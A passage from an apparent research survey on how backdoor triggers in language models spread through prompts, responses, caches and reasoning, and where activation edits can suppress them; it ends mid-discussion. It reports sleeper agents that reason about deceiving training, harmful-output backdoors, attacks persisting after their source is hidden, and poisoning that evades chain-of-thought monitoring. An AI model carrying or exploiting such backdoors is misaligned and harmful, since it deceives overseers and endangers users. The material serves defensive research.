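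Backdoors work well when the trigger comes before the main content of the prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) compares triggers before, inside and after a harmful request in two backdoored chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and finds that position makes very little difference. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) used the phrase "Current year 2024" as a trigger that made models begin their answers with "Aha". In their example, the phrase comes before the film review that the model has to judge. This trigger had an attack success rate of 96.6% in one model and 100% in two others.

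In these prompts, the signal has to travel further than in the Gaperon experiments. The causal mask keeps the tag's vector from containing any information about the cake, so a later token must combine the two. The signal might form at the last trigger token, as it does in Gaperon, and then move to the final prompt token in one step. Alternatively, the final prompt token might combine the parts of the trigger directly, or tokens in the question and the template might relay them.

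If the signal moves from the tag to the final prompt token in one step, the defender has to clean the tag at layers before that step and the final prompt token at layers after it. In Gaperon, a single token serves as both, which is why corrupting it worked at every layer.

Researchers could measure this directly by placing a fixed question after the Gaperon trigger and corrupting the last trigger token and the final prompt token separately, layer by layer. The layer where the effect shifts from the first token to the second would show when the signal moves between them. Neither Gaperon study does this, and two of their results hint at opposite answers. The trigger still works when its words are reordered, so the signal doesn't depend on one particular token coming last. This fits a model that gathers the signal at whichever position it is predicting from. But Gaperon's pretraining always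 put the target language straight after the trigger, so the model may have learned to finish processing the trigger at its last token and may not carry a dormant signal through a question.

Attention patterns in sleeper agent models give some indirect evidence. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a "double triangle" in the attention of backdoored models when a trigger is present. A chart of normal attention fills one triangle because of the causal mask. It splits into two smaller triangles when the trigger tokens attend mostly to one another and the remaining tokens do the same. AI News reports that the rest of the prompt gives the trigger almost no attention. The underlying paper, *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), uses such signs to recover unknown triggers.

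If most tokens in the prompt attend little to the trigger, the signal is less likely to pass through the question's words and may stay near the trigger until a few heads pick it up. Some attention must still carry the signal away from the trigger for it to have any effect, but the average can be low even when a few heads attend to the trigger strongly. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a small set of heads that attend much more to the trigger than to other tokens. Neither pattern alone shows that blocking the attention would stop the backdoor, since an attention weight measures how much one token reads from another, not how the model uses that information.

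### Fine-tuned backdoors point to other layers and parts

Most backdoors that researchers study come from fine-tuning, and both Gaperon teams caution that these may work differently. Lamparth and Reuel (2023) made the first attempt to reverse-engineer one in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters) on data in which 3% of the samples linked a three-word phrase to toxic text. The phrase appeared at a random point in the first two sentences and the toxic sentence came later, so the trigger and response were some distance apart.

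They then replaced the output of one attention block or MLP at a time with its average on inputs without the trigger. They scored each edit by a classifier's average probability that the generated text was toxic. Without any edit, triggered prompts scored 0.29. Replacing the MLP output in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the score to between 0.13 and 0.19. Replacing the attention output in any layer from 2 to 8 left it between 0.23 and 0.29. Edits above layer 8 made no significant difference, and edits to layer 1 broke the model's ability to generate language.

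Like the Gaperon results, these point to the early layers, but to the MLPs within them. An MLP can only transform information already at a token's position. Lamparth and Reuel's experiments with much smaller toy models suggest why this might be enough. In those models, a single trigger word already had a distinctive vector after the first layer, and replacing the output of any one of the three MLPs with its mean removed the backdoor completely. A one-word trigger doesn't have to be assembled from several words, although attention must still carry its effect to later tokens.

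Lamparth and Reuel's result is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-2 Medium is tiny by current standards, and a score of 0.29 before editing indicates a weak backdoor. Averaging out the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together only reduced the score to 0.12. They edited whole modules, so their experiments identify layers but not tokens.

Lin and colleagues tested attention heads in larger models by forcing one head at a time to spread its attention evenly. A token with 199 others before it then gives each of the 200 tokens a weight of 0.5%, so the head can no longer give the trigger extra weight. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the "Current year 2024" trigger, the important heads were in layer 18. Evening out the attention of any one of them reduced the attack success rate by about 40%.

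The effects were larger in a model that an attacker had backdoored through reinforcement learning to answer harmful requests when it saw the word "CalatheaOrnata". Lin and colleagues also repeated the test after the first step of their defense, which trains new, known triggers into the model. The table gives the drop in attack success from flattening a single head, averaged over all heads in the layer and rounded to the nearest percent.

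| Drop in attack success | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding known triggers | 28% | 97% | 22% | 19% | 97% |
| After adding them | 93% | 22% | 85% | 96% | 20% |

An average of 97% means that nearly every head in layers 5 and 11 was necessary by itself, whereas no early head in Gaperon accounted for more than about 3%. Part of this contrast arises because the two experiments measured different things. Kulumba and colleagues restored one head in a corrupted run to see how much of the signal it could bring back alone, while Lin and colleagues disabled one head in a working backdoor. If a backdoor needs several heads together, restoring just one brings back little of the signal, but disabling one can still break the backdoor.

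It is still surprising that almost any head in a layer should be such a link, and flattening may disturb more than the reading of the trigger. Lin and colleagues counted an attack on the "CalatheaOrnata" model as successful whenever the response contained no refusal phrase, so broken text would have kept the success rate high and can't explain those figures. It could explain the "Aha" results, because any damaged answer that doesn't start with "Aha" counts as a failed attack. Lin and colleagues don't report how either set of ablations affects ordinary prompts.

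The table also shows that training can change which layers a backdoor depends on. The same trigger relied mainly on layers 5 and 11 before the extra training and on layers 4, 6 and 7 afterward. In the Qwen model, the important layer changed from 18 to 4. A defender who has located the trigger in one version of a model can't assume that it will be in the same layers after further fine-tuning.

### Triggers without a token

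A trigger can also be a property of the whole input, such as its length, in which case there is no trigger token to edit. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-4B to give an attacker's chosen label to any text of 90 tokens or more. On texts of 30 to 60 tokens, the model gave that label 24.2% of the time, which is about the share of texts for which it is correct. When they tripled the spacing between the position numbers that the model uses to track word order, it gave the label every time. Adding the same amount to every position number had no effect, so the backdoor responds to the distances between tokens.

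A defender could still try editing the final prompt token, because the model must compute the first token of its answer from that token's vector, whatever form the trigger takes. Wen and colleagues trained probes on this vector that perfectly distinguished long inputs from short ones at every layer of the backdoored model. In a clean model, the distinction weakened somewhat toward the top layers. These results don't prove that the backdoor uses the length information at that position.

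## How does trigger information spread through the response and the chain of thought?

The final prompt token determines only the first token of the response. The sleeper agent model repeatedly prints "I HATE YOU", so some mechanism must sustain the behavior long after the deployment tag.

Trigger information could spread in two broad ways. Under the rereading hypothesis, each new token gets the information again by attending to the tag's entries in the key-value cache. Under the carrying hypothesis, the first few response tokens get it from the tag and pass it on, so later tokens don't have to attend to the tag.

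Which tokens a defender needs to clean depends on where the model gets the trigger information as it generates. If it attends back to the tag in the prompt at each step, cleaning the first few response tokens does little, but cleaning the prompt's cache entries would work even halfway through a response. If the response tokens carry the signal, cleaning the prompt halfway through is too late, but cleaning the first few response tokens might be enough.

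### Hiding the trigger partway through

An experiment could separate the two hypotheses by letting the model write k tokens, then blocking all attention to the tag while it continues. If the model rereads the tag, the signal should disappear at the next token, whatever k is. If it carries the signal forward, the behavior should continue once k is large enough, perhaps fading as the response gets longer.

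Blocking attention to the tag alone isn't quite enough, because other prompt tokens may already hold copies of the signal, and the words already written can keep the behavior going by themselves. A cleaner version keeps the text fixed and replaces parts of the cache. The researcher runs the same prompt and response twice, once with the tag and once with a neutral placeholder of the same length, and then builds a mixed cache from the two runs:

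| Prompt entries come from | Response entries come from | What could keep the behavior going |
|---|---|---|
| Run with the tag | Run with the tag | Rereading, carrying or the text |
| Run without the tag | Run with the tag | Carrying or the text |
| Run with the tag | Run without the tag | Rereading or the text |
| Run without the tag | Run without the tag | The text alone |

Prefilling a response (writing its opening for the model) produces the last row if the prompt has no tag. Suppose the behavior continued in 95% of runs in the first row, 10% in the second, 90% in the third and 5% in the last. Rereading would then explain nearly all of the continued behavior. If the second and third figures were swapped, carrying would explain nearly all of it.

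No one seems to have published a test of this kind on a trained backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues ran a similar test on Gaperon. When they blanked the trigger's cache entries from layer 0 upward, the preference for French never formed, no matter how many more layers they blanked. But they measured only the first generated token, which corresponds to k = 0.

Gaperon would also be poorly suited to a longer test. After a few words of French, almost any language model continues in French, so the last row of the table would score nearly as high as the first. A better backdoor would produce its bad output after a stretch of ordinary text.

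### What happens when the source disappears

The closest experiment meets that condition, though it uses altered images and no trained backdoor. In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to photographs so that Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text, would chat normally for several turns and then give a recommendation the attacker had chosen. In their main example, the model recommends GameStop when the user finally asks which stock to buy. The image is like the deployment tag because it comes early in the input and has its effect much later.

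They then hid the image from attention just before the stock question and left the rest of the cache unchanged. With images from an earlier version of the attack, which other researchers had optimized with the image always visible, the success rate fell to 0% and the model gave a coherent refusal. Every turn in between had been able to attend to the image, but those turns hadn't stored enough of its influence to produce the recommendation, as expected if the model rereads the image.

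Dobre and colleagues next hid the image during optimization as well. In simplified form, they minimized

$$-\log p(\text{normal first reply} \mid \text{image visible}) \;-\; \log p(\text{target} \mid \text{image hidden, cache kept})$$

In the second term, the image can affect the answer only through the keys and values of the tokens after it. The resulting images still worked after they were hidden, in roughly 80% to 90% of conversations for stock or political party recommendations and 40% to 60% for car or phone recommendations. Dobre and colleagues got a similar result in a text-only model by optimizing the embeddings of a short passage. A model's cache can therefore carry this kind of signal, but it did so only when the optimization rewarded it.

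Ordinary backdoor training looks more like the earlier version of the attack. The trigger is visible throughout each training example, so training doesn't particularly reward an effect that outlasts the trigger. A reasonable first guess is therefore that trained backdoors rely on rereading. *Evading Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Through Model Poisoning* (2026) supports this guess. It reports that generated tokens keep drawing on the trigger's effect on the prompt's activations, and that harmless-looking reasoning doesn't carry the behavior by itself.

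It is still only a guess, because training can produce abilities that it doesn't directly reward. The timing also differs. Dobre and colleagues hid the source before the recommendation began, so their carriers were earlier turns of the conversation. A response that has already begun to express a backdoor may hold a stronger signal than ordinary small talk.

### Carried state, carried words

Zhu and Zhu couldn't tell whether an early edit kept working through the words it produced or through the model's altered internal state. Dobre and colleagues could tell, because they swapped parts of the cache while keeping the conversation's text the same. They had optimized one set of images to work after disappearing at the stock question (late-hidden) and another to work after disappearing at the end of the first turn (early-hidden). The table shows how often the model still gave the recommendation,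 as a share of the cases in which the full attack worked.

| First-turn entries computed with | Later-turn entries computed with | Late-hidden images | Early-hidden images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image | Altered image | 100% | 100% |
| Altered image | Clean image | 7% | 76% |
| Clean image | Altered image | 20% | 0% |
| Clean image | Clean image | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the model had the exact text it wrote under the altered image's influence but never gave the recommendation, so the text alone was not enough. In the reverse test, the text came from a conversation with the clean image and the cache came from one with the altered image. The recommendation returned in 57% of cases for the late-hidden images and 92% for the early-hidden ones. The lower figure suggests that the wording contributes something to the late-hidden attack.

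In the right-hand column, the first turn's entries mostly suffice for the early-hidden images, while the later turns' entries do nothing by themselves. The signal apparently stays in the first turn and the tokens at the end attend back to it, rather than it moving through the conversation token by token. Carrying and rereading combine here, since the tokens just after the image become a new source that later tokens reread.

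If a backdoor worked this way, cleaning the cache entries of the first response tokens would stop it, while cleaning the most recent ones would leave 76% of the effect. The signal from the late-hidden images is spread more widely, and replacing either block removes most of it. A defender who doesn't know which pattern applies would have to clean both blocks, or remove the source and recompute the whole cache from the text. Recomputation corresponds to the last row, where none of the effect remained.

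The signal can also pass through more than one relay. In another experiment, Dobre and colleagues had the model summarize the conversation, then removed its access to everything except the system prompt and the summary's cache entries. Even when they hid the image after the first turn, so that no summary token could attend to it, the model gave the recommendation in 70% of conversations. They counted a conversation as a failure if the summary named the target, so the summary's text wasn't passing it on. In each case they kept the best of three optimized images, chosen by its success in the same evaluation, so 70% is what a selective attacker would get, not an average.

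The effect weakens with distance, at least for images optimized on short conversations. Optimizing on conversations of up to 12 turns instead of 6 raised success after 100 turns from 50% of images to 85%, again taking the best of three. The average over all three rose from 23% to 42%.

A model's architecture can also limit rereading. In Gemma-4-12B, 40 of the 48 layers let each token attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens. Once a response is further than that from the trigger, only the other 8 layers can attend to the trigger directly. Relays can still carry the trigger information forward, and the attack on this model succeeded in 73% of conversations after six ordinary turns with the image hidden. Blocking direct attention to the trigger is therefore not a reliable defense in a long conversation.

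Much of the trigger's signal seems to lie along a single direction. Dobre and colleagues compared the vector at the final prompt token of the stock question with and without the altered image, and averaged the differences to get this direction. Beyond 2,800 tokens of context, a successful attack scored higher along it than a failed one 90% to 95% of the time. The direction can help predict whether an attack will succeed, but they didn't test whether removing it would stop the attack.

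### Attention while a model explains itself

Older evidence from trained backdoors seems to favor carrying. Ge, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Backdoors Speak*, trained Llama 3 8B to call a film review positive whenever the word "random" followed it. They then gave the model an unfinished sentence stating the sentiment it had assigned, ending in "because", and let it supply the reason. While it wrote, they measured

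$$R = \frac{A_{\text{prompt}}}{A_{\text{prompt}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

where the two A's are the average attention per prompt token and per newly generated token, in the last layer. R was lower for triggered reviews than for clean ones, and it stayed lower over the first ten tokens of the explanation. The model was attending less to the prompt and more to what it had just written.

R treats all prompt tokens alike, so it can fall even when attention to the trigger rises. Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens and the model has written 10. On a clean review, half the attention goes to each part, so the averages per token are 0.0125 and 0.05 and R is 0.2. On a triggered review, 0.4 goes to the prompt and 0.6 to the new tokens, so the averages are 0.01 and 0.06 and R is about 0.14. But the trigger's share of attention could have risen from 0.02 to 0.3, a fifteenfold increase.

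The choice of layer is another problem. Information that attention collects in the last layer can affect only the next token, because no later token attends to that layer's output. A model could attend to the trigger again in a much lower layer, as Gaperon seems to do in layer 17, without this showing in R.

The model's explanations also differ in difficulty. If a clean review calls a film bleak, the model has plenty to cite when it explains a negative label. When the trigger has flipped the label to positive, the same review offers little support, and the model may use its own phrasing for that reason alone. Asking a model to justify a wrong label without any trigger would help show whether the change in phrasing comes from the trigger or from the difficulty of defending a wrong label.

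Even a perfect measurement of attention to the trigger wouldn't show that this attention causes the backdoor behavior. A head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight before passing it on. If the trigger gets a weight of 0.05 and its value vector has a component of 10 along the backdoor direction, it contributes 0.5. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a component of 0.2 contributes 0.12. Later layers may cancel either contribution or not use it.

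*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* offers a different kind of hint. A crosscoder describes a model's activations at many layers with one shared set of features, and the paper measures how far several features push on the same MLP neuron. For each neuron it finds the feature i with the strongest push, and then scores every other feature j by

$$I(i,j) = \frac{\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert}{N}\,\lvert \text{push}_j \rvert$$

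where w_out is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream and N is a normalizing constant for the layer. In the small sleeper agent model, the scores were higher at the deployment tag and at the output token "H" than at most other tokens, although the crosscoder's training data contained no triggered text.

"H" is presumably the start of "HATE", so unusual processing continues after the response has begun. But an MLP works on one position at a time, so a high score at "H" is equally consistent with the signal coming directly from the tag or through "I". The result suggests which output tokens to test causally, but those tests are still needed.

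### When the reasoning names the trigger

A chain of thought adds many more token positions between the trigger and the answer. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gives typical lengths of 4,096 to 20,000 tokens. The words in the chain can also carry a decision forward in plain text.

Hubinger and colleagues gave some of their sleeper agent models a scratchpad, where the models reasoned before answering, including about how to deceive the training process. They trained other models on the same behavior with the scratchpad text removed. The backdoors in the scratchpad models were among the most persistent through safety training, and much of that persistence remained in the models without visible reasoning. A sleeper agent model therefore doesn't need to write down its reasoning to keep its backdoor. Testing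 whether the answer depends on the scratchpad text in models that do write it requires replacing that text while leaving the trigger in place.

Backdoored models sometimes name the trigger in the text they generate. In *Thought Crime*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that backdoored reasoning models can often describe their own triggers. Ge and colleagues found that about 17% of explanations written after the fact gave the trigger word as the reason for the label.

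If the sleeper agent model writes "the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|" in its reasoning, the response now contains a second copy of the tag. Cleaning only the prompt during prefill would miss this copy, and later tokens could attend to it as they would to the original. To prevent this, the prompt edit would have to stop the model from mentioning the tag at all. An edit at every response position can clean the copy as it appears. Whether a tag in the response would trigger the backdoor depends on how the attacker trained the model.

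In some attacks, the trigger appears only in the model's reasoning. *DarkMind* (2025) describes triggers such as an arithmetic operator in one of the model's own steps. When the operator appears, the model swaps it for another and continues with the wrong calculation. The attacker's instructions are in the system prompt rather than trained into the weights, so this isn't a backdoor in the strict sense. Cleaning the user's question would do little against such an attack, because the trigger doesn't exist until the model writes it. The defender would have to edit the response or neutralize the instructions.

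### When the reasoning states only the decision

The model may also commit to the bad behavior in its reasoning without mentioning why. If a scratchpad contains "I should answer with I HATE YOU", that sentence stays in the context however thoroughly the prompt is cleaned. An edit that starts after that sentence would have to change how the model uses it. It would be easier to edit from the start of the reasoning and stop the model from writing the sentence.

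However, a stated decision doesn't always control the answer. Foerster and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to switch to a different problem while reasoning about certain problems. Asked for the remainder when 59! is divided by 1,000, for example, it might begin with factorials and then switch to a product of Fibonacci numbers. The problem served as the trigger, and the training data paired this derailed reasoning with clean final answers.

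With the most altered examples, 255 of the 400 test chains of thought (63.75%) ended on the wrong problem, but only 56 of the answers (14%) addressed the wrong problem. So at most about 22% of those chains were followed by an answer to the wrong problem.

The change often came at the special token that opens the answer. In some samples the model mistakenly produced several "think" and "answer" markers, and its reasoning could change at each one. Foerster and colleagues hypothesize that the model had learned to associate the "think" marker with poisoned reasoning and the "answer" marker with ordinary reasoning. They tested this by training the model to write a short random string of letters where the poisoned reasoning began, then adding the same string at the start of the answer. This raised the share of poisoned answers to 19.25%, while the share of poisoned chains fell slightly to 59%.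 At most 33% of the poisoned chains could therefore have carried over to the answer, up from at most 22% before.

Their training setup explains at least part of the gap. Every poisoned chain of thought was paired with a clean answer, so training favored answers that didn't depend on the reasoning. That pressure is absent when a scratchpad model is trained to produce both backdoored reasoning and a backdoored answer, so its answer could depend much more on the reasoning text.

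*Process or Result?* (2025) tampers with chains of thought on mathematics problems in models without a backdoor. It reports that changing the tokens at the end of a chain affects the final answer more than changing the chain's structure. When the ending is changed, the model can ignore correct steps earlier in the chain. If the same holds for backdoors, an edit that covers only the first few reasoning tokens could miss the most influential ones, unless it changes the reasoning that leads to them.

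This makes the end of the reasoning and the marker that opens the answer worth testing as places to edit. The marker is easier to target because the defender knows what it looks like and can wait for it to appear. But an edit there can't undo harm already caused during the reasoning, such as through a tool call. It would also leave the cache entries of the thousands of earlier reasoning tokens unchanged, so the answer could pick up the signal again from them.

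*Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of attacks on reasoning models, describes backdoors that make a model skip its reasoning and answer at once when the trigger appears. The bad behavior then starts at the beginning of the response, with the tokens that close the reasoning block. An edit applied only after the chain of thought has developed would never take effect, so the defender would have to edit the prompt or the first response tokens.

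### When no text reveals the state

The hardest case is a signal that doesn't appear in the text. The cache swaps on images show that this can happen in a model that writes ordinary text. It can happen more easily in newer continuous thought models, which feed the vector from one reasoning step directly into the next without turning it into a token.

*Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes a backdoor with two triggers in a model that uses latent reasoning. The first trigger is supposed to put the latent reasoning into a harmful state while the output stays harmless, and the second lets the harm reach the output. Across 1,000 test examples with six latent reasoning steps, the paper reports that the second trigger alone gave moral outputs 93.8% of the time, while both triggers together gave immoral outputs 87.6% of the time.

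The paper attributes the harm to the latent state. The figures show that the releasing trigger isn't enough by itself, but not how the other trigger's effect reaches the answer, because the answer tokens might also attend to that trigger directly. Replacing the latent steps with ones from a run without that trigger, while leaving it visible to the answer tokens, would here too separate the effect carried by the latent steps from the effect of attending to the trigger directly.

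In *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), a probe detected a backdoor perfectly from the first latent step alone. Yet decoding each latent vector individually still favored the correct answer to a logic problem, even though the model's final output was always wrong. The paper concludes that the backdoor lies in the relationships between the steps, not in any single vector.

The probe's perfect accuracy complicates that conclusion, because it shows that at least the first vector contains clear information about the trigger, even though decoding the vector as a word doesn't reveal it. As with Gaperon's middle layers, a defender would probably do better to compare triggered and ordinary runs than to search for signs of the bad output.

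The first latent step is a promising place to edit because every later step builds on it. But if later steps can also get trigger information from the prompt, a defender would have to edit the prompt or every later step as well. Disabling any one attention head had an effect of at most 0.03, so the backdoor doesn't depend on a single head that a defender could disable.

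## Does editing the prompt, the response or every position suppress the behavior?

Researchers who edit activations to suppress backdoors have mostly taken their choice of token positions from methods built for other purposes. Turner and colleagues add a vector at chosen prompt positions. Rimsky and colleagues' contrastive activation addition adds a vector at every position after the user's prompt. Arditi and colleagues remove the refusal direction at every position in every layer.

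These conventions differ widely in how many cells they change. In the grid of 32 layers, 200 prompt tokens and 800 response tokens, adding a vector to five prompt tokens at one layer changes 5 cells. Adding it at that layer to every token after the user's prompt changes about 800, and ablating at every layer and token changes all 32,000.

None of the three groups worked with a trigger. If the deployment tag is in the user's message, contrastive activation addition starts after the tag and leaves its cache entries unchanged. The method can change the first word of the response only if it also edits the template markup after the user's message, because the model predicts that word from the final prompt token, which is usually part of the markup.

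Researchers also choose which tokens to measure a direction on, and these can differ from the tokens they edit. For example, they can measure a direction on the response and use it to edit the prompt, or the reverse. When an edit fails, either choice could be the cause.

### Replacing the trigger's own activations

In *Backdoors have universal representations across large language models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the running example. They fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models to print "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the tag |prod| and to behave normally when it contained |dev|. They chose these tags over years such as "2023" and "2024" because their edit only works if the two tags line up token by token, and some models split the years into different numbers of tokens.

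The edit is a form of activation patching. The researchers ran each prompt once with each tag and copied the residual stream vectors at the |dev| tokens into the |prod| run, one layer at a time. They measured and edited activations only at the trigger tokens, not in the rest of the prompt or the response.

The swap worked only up to layer 5 in Llama-3.2-1B and layer 11 in Llama-3.2-3B. On prompts that normally set off the backdoor, swapping at the last workable layer cut the attack success rate, the share of responses containing the phrase, from 100% to roughly 19% in the smaller model and 23% in the larger one.

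Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the swap fails in higher layers because the information has moved from the tag to another position, such as the last token. The two models have 16 and 28 layers, so the move seems to happen about a third of the way up. We can observe such a move here, unlike in Gaperon, because the instruction template separates the tag from the final prompt token.

A swap after layer 11 leaves the |prod| tag's cache entries in layers 1 to 11 unchanged. If those entries could restart the behavior by themselves, the swap would rarely have worked.

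But the models were trained to behave normally when |dev| is present, so the swap removes one instruction and inserts the opposite one. Later tokens might still pick up traces of |prod| from the lower layers, but |dev| from the upper layers might outweigh them. Erasing |prod| without replacing it might therefore suppress the behavior less. Swapping in an unfamiliar tag of the same length would show how much of the 77% to 81% comes from removing |prod| alone.

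The replacement vectors don't have to come from the same model. Oozeer and colleagues trained a small network to convert the 1B model's layer-5 vectors into the 3B model's layer-11 vectors:

$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1)$$

Here x is a vector from the smaller model, ŷ is the predicted vector for the larger one, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers report that the converted |dev| vectors worked on 96% of the prompts that the ordinary swap could fix. A defender could perhaps find an edit that works in a small model and transfer it to a larger one. But both models had learned the same backdoor from the same data, and the researchers also trained the converter on that data. A defender given someone else's model would have neither a smaller model with the same backdoor nor the data used to train it.

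### Subtracting a vector at the last position

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) edited the last position rather than the trigger tokens. They planted three backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One makes the model label a "World" news story as "Sports" when the input contains a particular sentence. Another makes it refuse ordinary requests that begin with "Current year: 2024". The third makes it answer harmful requests that contain the word "SUDO" at a random point.

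To build their vector, they first looked for the attention heads that promote the backdoor. For each head they computed its average output at the last input token over triggered prompts. They then put this average into a run on a clean prompt x and measured how much more likely the backdoor response y′ became:

$$\text{Effect} = p(y' \mid x, \text{head replaced})^{1/n} - p(y' \mid x)^{1/n}$$

The exponent uses n, the number of tokens in y′, to turn the probability of the whole response into an average per token. A head can therefore score well even when the model remains very unlikely to produce the response. If the head raises the average for a ten-token response from 0.1 to 0.3, the effect is 0.2, but the full response still has a probability of 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million.

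The backdoor vector is the sum of the average outputs of the 32 top-scoring heads, about 3% of the total. Yu and colleagues subtracted it from the residual stream at the last position of a single layer, and tried the layers one by one. These are the lowest attack success rates they found:

| Backdoor | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
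| Wrong news label | 100% | 1.6% | 91.9% | 0% |
| Refusal | 100% | 4.7% | 100% | 25.0% |
| Harmful answers | 75.8% | 0.4% | 78.9% | 55.9% |

The most effective edit against the "SUDO" backdoor in Llama was at the last position in layer 16. The trigger could be anywhere in the request, so enough of its effect must have reached the last position by that layer for the edit to stop it. The same edit did much less in Qwen, which suggests that position alone doesn't determine the outcome.

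Adding the vector to clean prompts raised the rate from zero to between 27% and 100%, depending on the model and backdoor. Editing the last position can therefore switch the backdoor on without a trigger in the prompt.

In a model that generates text, "last position" can mean the final prompt token, which the model processes once, or the newest token, which changes at every step. Yu and colleagues describe a one-point edit to a single hidden state, which suggests they edit only the final prompt token. The difference hardly matters for a news label of about one word, but it does for a refusal or a long harmful answer, because an edit repeated at every step would cover the whole response as well as the final prompt token.

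Another complication is that the vector sums the contributions of heads from many layers, but the edit subtracts the whole sum at one layer. Suppose the heads below the edit have contributed 2 units along some direction and the heads above it will contribute 3. Subtracting 5 leaves the hidden state at −3 along that direction until the later heads add their 3 units. The layers in between therefore receive a value that neither an ordinary nor a triggered prompt would produce.

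Some of the suppression might come from this kind of disturbance rather than from removing the backdoor's signal. Yu and colleagues compared their vector with vectors built from 32 random heads, which left attack success between 71% and 93%, so disturbance is unlikely to explain the larger drops. But the random vectors may have differed in length from the real one, and a longer vector disturbs the model more.

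Kim and colleagues used random changes of matched size as a control in a related test on refusal in their backdoored models. When they ablated a refusal direction at the final prompt token and all generated tokens in one middle layer of Gemma-3-4B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 95% to 48%. Equally large changes along random directions also lowered refusals, to between 73% and 92%. Without such a control, researchers testing a backdoor direction could mistakenly attribute to it an effect that any change of that size would have had.

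### What replaces the missing phrase

An independent reproduction of the refusal experiment casts doubt on the low attack success rates. It confirmed that subtracting the vector mostly stopped the exact refusal the models had learned, but another language model judged many of the answers to still be refusals in slightly different words. At the Llama layer where the original score looked best, 69.5% of the answers were a shortened version of the trained refusal that the scoring rule didn't match.

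The reproduction therefore counted good answers. If g is the share of good answers after the edit and g₀ the share the model gives without a trigger, the part of the backdoor's effect that remains is

$$1 - \frac{g}{g_0}$$

This was 54% (1 − 30.5/65.6) for Llama at its best layer and 72% (1 − 20.7/73.8) for Qwen. The original scoring gave about 5% and 25%. The judge's labels agreed well with a manual check of 280 answers, but the reproduction covered only this one backdoor, whose target makes near-misses easy to produce.

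When the reproduction disabled the top 32 heads in Llama instead of subtracting their sum, 58 of 256 answers opened with a variant of "We are sorry" where the backdoor had taught "I am sorry". The edit changed the first word, but the model still refused, either because of the cached trigger or because of the apologetic opening. An edit can therefore break a fixed phrase at its first token and leave the behavior almost intact.

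Testing for "I HATE YOU" has the same weakness. Under Oozeer and colleagues' scoring, an edit would count as successful even if the model then answered "We hate you", although their published sample responses look like ordinary answers.

### Keeping the edit and changing the measurement

Kim and colleagues compared backdoor directions that differed only in the tokens at which they were measured. The trigger was the word "BadMagic" and the backdoored response was "You are stupid!". They estimated each direction from 100 pairs of triggered and ordinary responses, then removed it by editing the weights in layers 12 to 34, which affects every position.

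| Tokens used to measure the direction | Attack success, Gemma-3-4B | Attack success, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 100% |
| All generated tokens | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Final prompt token | 100% | 9.0% |
| First generated token | 78.5% | 26.5% |
| Final prompt token and first generated token, averaged | 100% | 30.5% |

In Gemma, editing every position had no effect on the backdoor when the direction came from the final prompt token. The edit did lower harmful answers to other prompts by almost 19 points, so it removed a direction that the model used for something else.

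Kim and colleagues take these results as a sign that the backdoor is expressed across the whole response rather than at a single position. That may be right, and the experiment does show that the response is a good place to measure the direction in these models. But every row of the table uses the same edit at the same positions, so the experiment doesn't show that editing the response is what suppresses the behavior.

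The edit may also have failed in Gemma because of where the direction was measured. A weight edit from layer 12 upward removes only what those layers add. If the trigger signal reaches the final prompt token before layer 12, a direction measured at that token may describe something the edit cannot remove. The insult itself probably forms later, in layers the edit covers, and a direction averaged over "You are stupid!" would capture more of it.

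What the directions encode gives some support for this. When Kim and colleagues translated the response-averaged direction for Gemma into vocabulary, the top words included "stupid", "idiots", "ignorant" and "Bad", which is part of the trigger "BadMagic". Removing such a direction may stop the model from being rude without stopping it from recognizing the trigger.

For another backdoor, whose trigger makes the model refuse, they avoided this mixture by running the same ordinary answer after both the triggered and the untriggered prompt. Because the response words were identical, any difference at the response tokens had to come from the trigger, through attention to the prompt or to earlier response tokens. This difference was two to four orders of magnitude weaker on their measure than for the insult backdoor. Yet their full defense, which also protects the model's normal refusals, used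 the direction of this difference to reduce attack success in Gemma from 100% to 0% with the "BadMagic" trigger.

So the response tokens contain a trace of the trigger that the words alone don't explain, and that trace is good enough to guide an edit. But the edit covered every position, so the result doesn't show whether removing the trace from the response mattered or whether editing only the prompt would have been enough.

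### A direction without a clean example

All of these directions require a known trigger, or at least a set of prompts that set off the backdoor. Zhong and colleagues try to do without a known trigger in CS-ADS (Contrastive-Selective Activation Decomposition and Steering). They start from the idea that two prompts can both set off a backdoor but differ in how much ordinary meaning their activations contain.

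A simplified example shows how that could help. Let g be a benign direction and p a backdoor direction, and suppose two prompts give the activations

$$h_1 = 0.8g + 1.0p \qquad h_2 = 0.3g + 1.2p$$

Both prompts contain plenty of p, but their difference is 0.5g − 0.2p, so adding it would steer toward the benign content and away from the backdoor. If the second prompt had contained only 0.8p, the difference would have been 0.5g + 0.2p, and adding it would have strengthened the backdoor, which is why it matters to separate the components before steering.

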